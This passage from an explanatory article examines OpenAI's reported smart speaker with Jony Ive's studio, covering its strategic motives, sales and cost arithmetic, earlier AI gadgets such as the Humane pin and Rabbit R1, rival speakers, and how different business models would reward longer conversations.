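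OpenAI's second stated reason is to offer people something calmer than a phone. Ive may have a personal motive for this, as his friend Clive Grinyer said that Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone led to (Forlini and Herrera, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, 2026). Yet OpenAI is also reportedly developing a phone, two years after Altman said "I don't think you should try to do a better phone" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2024).

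### Getting out from under Apple and Google

Most people reach ChatGPT through a phone or computer that runs another company's software. Apple decides which assistant answers when someone holds down the iPhone's side button, and how much an app can hear or see in the background. It has traditionally taken up to 30% of the price of subscriptions bought inside iPhone apps, or up to $6 of a $20 monthly plan, though customers can avoid that by paying on OpenAI's website.

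OpenAI's partnership with Apple let Siri pass harder questions to ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple expanded a deal with Google to use Gemini models, which left ChatGPT as a backup, according to The Decoder's *New Apple-Google deal pushes ChatGPT to the sidelines on iPhone* (2026). Altman already regarded Apple as OpenAI's greatest long-term rival, ahead of Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Fortune (2025). Altman also objected that a phone can be turned off and can't scan the room around its owner, though privacy campaigners would see both as advantages.

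Forlini and Herrera describe a more defensive motive. OpenAI no longer has an undisputed lead in language models, so it needs people to keep using its models even when a rival's are as good. A speaker that runs only ChatGPT would help. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI is "being forced to build hardware" to control what its users experience.

A speaker would give OpenAI only part of that independence. It would reportedly respond to messages, but most of those messages are in services that Apple, Google and Meta run. Maya would probably also need her phone to set the speaker up. Its own phone would give OpenAI more independence, which may be why the company changed its mind about making one.

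### What the speaker could earn

OpenAI bought io Products for $6.5 billion in shares, so the purchase did not use up its cash. If OpenAI made $100 on each speaker after all its costs, it would need to sell 65 million to recover that sum.

All companies together now sell roughly that many in a year. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart speakers and displays in 2022, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Engadget's *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money* (2026). Shipments fell by 16.3%, 11.8% and 6.7% over the next three years, and IDC expected another fall of 9.6% in 2026, which would leave the market about 38% smaller than in 2022.

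The speaker also wouldn't do much to reduce OpenAI's losses. Engadget reports that, according to leaked documents, the company lost $38.5 billion in 2025. Selling ten million speakers at a profit of $100 each would cover less than 3% of that.

The purchase makes more sense if the speaker is the first of several products. In July, Brockman confirmed that OpenAI was building "a family of devices" but would not confirm the speaker, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026). Jitesh Ubrani, who tracks device sales at IDC, told Engadget that a speaker is the easiest way into hardware. Phones and smart glasses have more complicated supply chains, and mobile networks have to certify phones.

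Forecasts for the phone vary widely. Supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo first expected mass production in 2028, then moved his estimate to early 2027 and projected about 30 million units over 2027 and 2028 combined. The Next Web reports that OpenAI aims for hundreds of millions of units a year by the end of the decade, which would put it in the same range as Apple.

Kuo linked the earlier date partly to OpenAI's plan to go public. OpenAI filed the paperwork in June 2026, but Altman ruled out an offering that year, citing remaining safety work (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Brockman said in November that the company would be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). He added that most of its revenue now comes from businesses. A popular speaker would therefore show investors a new source of growth, though poor sales in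 the same year would be awkward. OpenAI has not publicly connected the speaker to the offering, and the device project began well before the filing.

In spring 2026 Fidji Simo, then an OpenAI executive, warned employees about being "distracted by side quests". She was talking about software projects such as Sora, the video generator OpenAI shut down in April, but Engadget thought the phrase described the speaker well.

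### Three gadgets that tried first

Three start-ups have already sold AI gadgets that people talk to. In the table, the figures for Humane come from The New York Times and The Verge, and the figures for the other two companies come from their founders.

| Gadget | Price | Sales or returns | Main complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin (2024) | $699, plus $24 a month | About 10,000 orders by launch; returns outpaced sales that summer | Slow answers, overheating, short battery life | HP bought most of the business for $116 million in 2025 and ended the service |
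| Rabbit R1 (2024) | $199 | About 100,000 sold; about 5,000 in use that September | Few working services, wrong answers, short battery life | Rabbit kept updating it |
| Friend pendant (2025) | $129 | About 3,000 sold by that autumn | Constant listening, unpleasant replies | Public backlash and few sales |

Humane's pin clipped to a shirt, answered questions aloud and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Two former Apple employees founded the company, and Altman was an investor. Humane had raised $241 million and hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. The pins stopped working within two weeks of HP taking over, and only recent buyers got refunds.

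Rabbit's R1 was a small orange box with a screen that was supposed to operate apps for its owner. At launch it worked with only four services. Android Authority then showed that the R1's software could run as an app on an ordinary phone, which left buyers wondering why they needed the box. The R1 sold well at first, but most buyers seem to have soon stopped using it. For OpenAI, the number still in use is more informative than early sales, because plenty of people will try a novel $199 gadget.

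Friend is the closest of the three to an AI companion. The pendant listened all day and sent its wearer messages through a phone. The company spent about $1 million advertising it on the New York subway, and people wrote complaints about surveillance and loneliness on the posters. Two Wired journalists who wore it found it snide. Companionship alone evidently didn't sell many pendants, even at $129. But sales by a tiny start-up with a hostile reception are a poor guide to what the maker of ChatGPT could sell.

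A home speaker avoids several of these problems because nobody has to wear it, and it can use home Wi-Fi and stay plugged in. It also doesn't have to replace a phone away from home, where the pin was competing with a much better product. Heat could still be a problem, since OpenAI would be fitting a battery, a camera and motors into something the size of a hockey puck.

The speaker shares the R1's main weakness, because anyone with a phone can already talk to ChatGPT for free. It would also record visitors, as Friend did. Like the pin, or the home robots whose owners mourned them, it could lose most of its value if OpenAI ended the service.

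### The speakers people can already buy

The table compares the reported device with its main rivals. Prices are US launch prices, and those for Apple's unreleased products come from earlier Bloomberg reports.

| Device | Price | Screen | Camera | Movement | Subscription | Latest usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI speaker (reported) | $300 to $400 | No | Yes | Moving parts | Unknown | Not on sale |
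| Amazon Echo Dot Max | $100 | No | No | None | Alexa+ comes with Amazon Prime, or costs $20 a month | 1 million Alexa+ users on all devices, June 2025 |
| Amazon Echo Show 11 | $220 | Yes | Yes | None | As above | As above |
| Google Home Speaker | $100 | No | No | None | From $10 a month for Gemini Live | None known |
| Apple home display (rumoured) | About $350 | Yes | Yes | None | Unknown | Not on sale |
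| Apple display on a robotic arm (rumoured) | About $1,000 | Yes | Yes | Arm turns the screen | Unknown | Not on sale |

Amazon's usage figure dates from when Alexa+ was still in early access, so it is too old to be a fair measure of the service. Engadget noted in July 2026 that Amazon had announced few milestones since then.

OpenAI would charge at least three times as much as Amazon and Google do for a basic speaker. Ubrani told Engadget that speakers under $100 have sold best and that "no one views this as a premium category". Apple's experience supports him. It launched the HomePod at $349 in 2018, cut the price to $299, discontinued the speaker in 2021, and released a new version two years later.

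The toughest competitor may be the speaker a household already owns. Amazon had sold more than 600 million Alexa devices by early 2025, and most of the newer ones can run Alexa+. Ubrani explained that owners have little reason to replace their hardware because the new features run on Amazon's servers. Maya could get a much better assistant on her old Echo for free.

Better conversation hasn't revived the market so far. Amazon made promises for Alexa+ similar to the ones OpenAI is making now, saying it would detect a user's tone and remember earlier parts of a conversation, but IDC saw no big change in sales. Critics liked the more natural conversation on Google's new speaker, particularly with Gemini Live, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the speaker sometimes ignored questions or got confused. GPT-Live might be better, but it would have to be much better to justify spending another $200.

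Movement would set OpenAI's speaker apart from the cheap ones, but Amazon has sold a moving device since 2021, when it released the $250 Echo Show 10. That device's screen turned to stay in the user's view. OpenAI's speaker has no screen, so its movement would have to appeal to buyers mostly by being charming.

### What does a conversation cost?

A talking speaker costs its maker money every time somebody uses it, whereas ordinary gadgets cost little after the sale. At the $0.05 a minute that outside developers pay for GPT-Live-1.1, 20 minutes of conversation a day would cost 20 × 365 × $0.05 = $365 a year, about the speaker's reported price.

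Suppose that a minute of conversation costs OpenAI only $0.01, that the speaker sells for $350, and that $100 of that is left to pay for conversations after parts, shipping and the shop's share. All three figures are guesses.

| Conversation per day | Yearly cost at $0.05 a minute | How long $100 lasts | Yearly cost at $0.01 a minute | How long $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $91 | 13 months | $18 | 5½ years |
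| 20 minutes | $365 | 3 months | $73 | 16 months |
| 60 minutes | $1,095 | 1 month | $219 | 5½ months |

If buyers pay only once, OpenAI could lose money on those who treat the speaker as company, though not on those who just set timers. Falling costs would help, but if the cost began at $0.01 a minute and halved every year, five years of talking for 20 minutes a day would still cost $141, more than the $100. These sums exclude the cost of listening while nobody is talking to the device and of analysing what its camera sees.

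A subscription at $20 a month, or $240 a year, would cover about 13 minutes of use a day at the higher cost and 66 at the lower one. But many of the most eager buyers probably pay for ChatGPT already, and OpenAI would gain nothing extra from them. If only one buyer in four started a new subscription, the average speaker would bring in $60 a year, enough for about 16 minutes a day at the lower cost.

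OpenAI has not announced how it would charge. It could include the speaker in existing plans, limit free conversation, or reserve the best voice features for subscribers, as Google does.

### Which business model rewards more talk?

If OpenAI charges a one-off price, every extra minute of conversation costs it money, so it would have no direct financial reason to keep Maya talking and some reason to keep answers short. It would also have a reason to cut back the service after it had made most of its sales, which is a different danger for an owner who has grown attached.

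Under a flat monthly fee, ten more minutes of conversation a day would cost OpenAI about $3 a month per subscriber at the lower rate, but it could still make money if they kept people subscribed. If a subscriber who talks for 20 minutes a day brings in $14 a month after costs and would normally stay for another year, losing that person would cost $168. OpenAI would recover the $3 if the extra minutes cut the chance of cancelling by about two percentage points a month. It would therefore profit more from attachment than from long conversations. In the British trial of warm and cold models, attachment grew even as people's enjoyment faded.

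Advertising gives OpenAI the strongest reason to prolong a conversation. If adverts earned two cents a minute and conversation cost one, OpenAI would make three times as much profit from an hour's conversation as from a 20-minute one. If it earned commission on purchases instead, it would make more by steering Maya towards a shop than by keeping her chatting.

OpenAI says it aims not to optimise for revenue or for time that doesn't benefit the user. Keeping to that aim would lose it little money if it charged a one-off price for the device, but a lot if it relied on adverts. However it charges, OpenAI also faces less direct pressure to increase use, because investors in a newly listed technology company tend to look closely at how often people use its products. Even use that loses money might therefore help the share price.

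### Why it might sell

OpenAI already has hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, an advantage Humane and Rabbit never had. If 1% of the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025 bought a speaker, OpenAI would sell eight million, about an eighth of the current world market. Those buyers would get a device designed by Ive's studio that already had information about them from their past chats.

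*OpenAI weekend news* (2026), a post on a personal technology blog, argues that a speaker is the best first product for OpenAI because Amazon and Apple have left an opening for one that doesn't depend on access to a phone. Wallace (2026), in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, makes a more modest comparison, to Amazon's speakers rather than the iPhone. Siegler, in *Can OpenAI Build Alexa Before Amazon Can Build ChatGPT?*, answers the title's question with "of course", but says the harder test is whether OpenAI can carry out a whole device strategy before its larger rivals do.

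Investors briefly seemed to take the threat seriously. After Bloomberg's July report, shares in Sonos, which makes expensive home speakers, fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to 赵's *媒体爆料：OpenAI首个AI设备是“智能音箱”，内置摄像头且方便携带*, though Webull put the fall at 9%. Apple's shares fell by less than 1%.

The fall in Sonos's share price is weak evidence of demand for OpenAI's speaker. Sonos shares had moved by more than 5% on 17 days in the year to June, according to StockStory's *Why Sonos (SONO) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026), and had closed 3.7% lower on the day Google unveiled its $100 speaker. Traders were betting that a new rival might take sales from Sonos, and they knew no more about the product than other Bloomberg readers. Sonos's chief executive, Thomas Conrad, argues that lasting value will come from "what surrounds the model in a real home", as quoted in CE Pro's *Sonos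 Is Reportedly Planning Something Big for AI in September* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, since Sonos sells the hardware and not the model.

The optimists have no sign that people will pay for the speaker. OpenAI has taken no pre-orders, held no public trials and announced no official price. Free use of ChatGPT on a phone is weak evidence that people would spend $350 on another way to use it.

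### Why it might not

People mostly use Amazon's Alexa speakers to play music, set timers and ask about the weather. Amazon had hoped they would shop by voice, but few did. Its devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, cited in TechRadar's *People are using their Alexa speakers as glorified timers*. Pixel Envy's *WSJ*, a blog post on the same report, cautions that the loss probably also covers products such as Kindles and Ring doorbells, so Alexa's share is unclear.

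Alexa lost almost $5 billion in 2018 even though people used it about a billion times a week, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*. That is nearly ten cents per request, although much of the money went on staff and cheap hardware. OpenAI plans to charge far more for its device than Amazon did, but long conversations with a large model also cost more to provide than a weather report.

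In 2022, 62% of people without a smart speaker told Edison Research that they had no interest in buying one, up from 46% five years earlier, Sherwood News reports. Some of that rise is probably because people who were interested in 2017 had bought one by 2022, so they were no longer counted among non-owners.

Others object to the company or the camera. "A beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit," Gary Sheng, who runs an AI agency, told Forlini and Herrera. The most popular comment on MacRumors' July roundup, with 59 votes, came from a reader who refused to give OpenAI a permanent camera at home. But people who comment on an Apple news site aren't typical shoppers, and many households bought an Echo despite similar worries.

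The sceptics' figures describe cheap speakers with limited assistants, so they can't show how buyers would respond to a much more capable assistant. Edison's survey took place before most people had used ChatGPT. Alexa+ and Gemini are fairer comparisons, but Amazon and Google delivered them largely as upgrades to speakers people already had, so sales of new speakers could stay flat even if owners loved the assistants. Neither company has published figures on how long people talk to these assistants each day.
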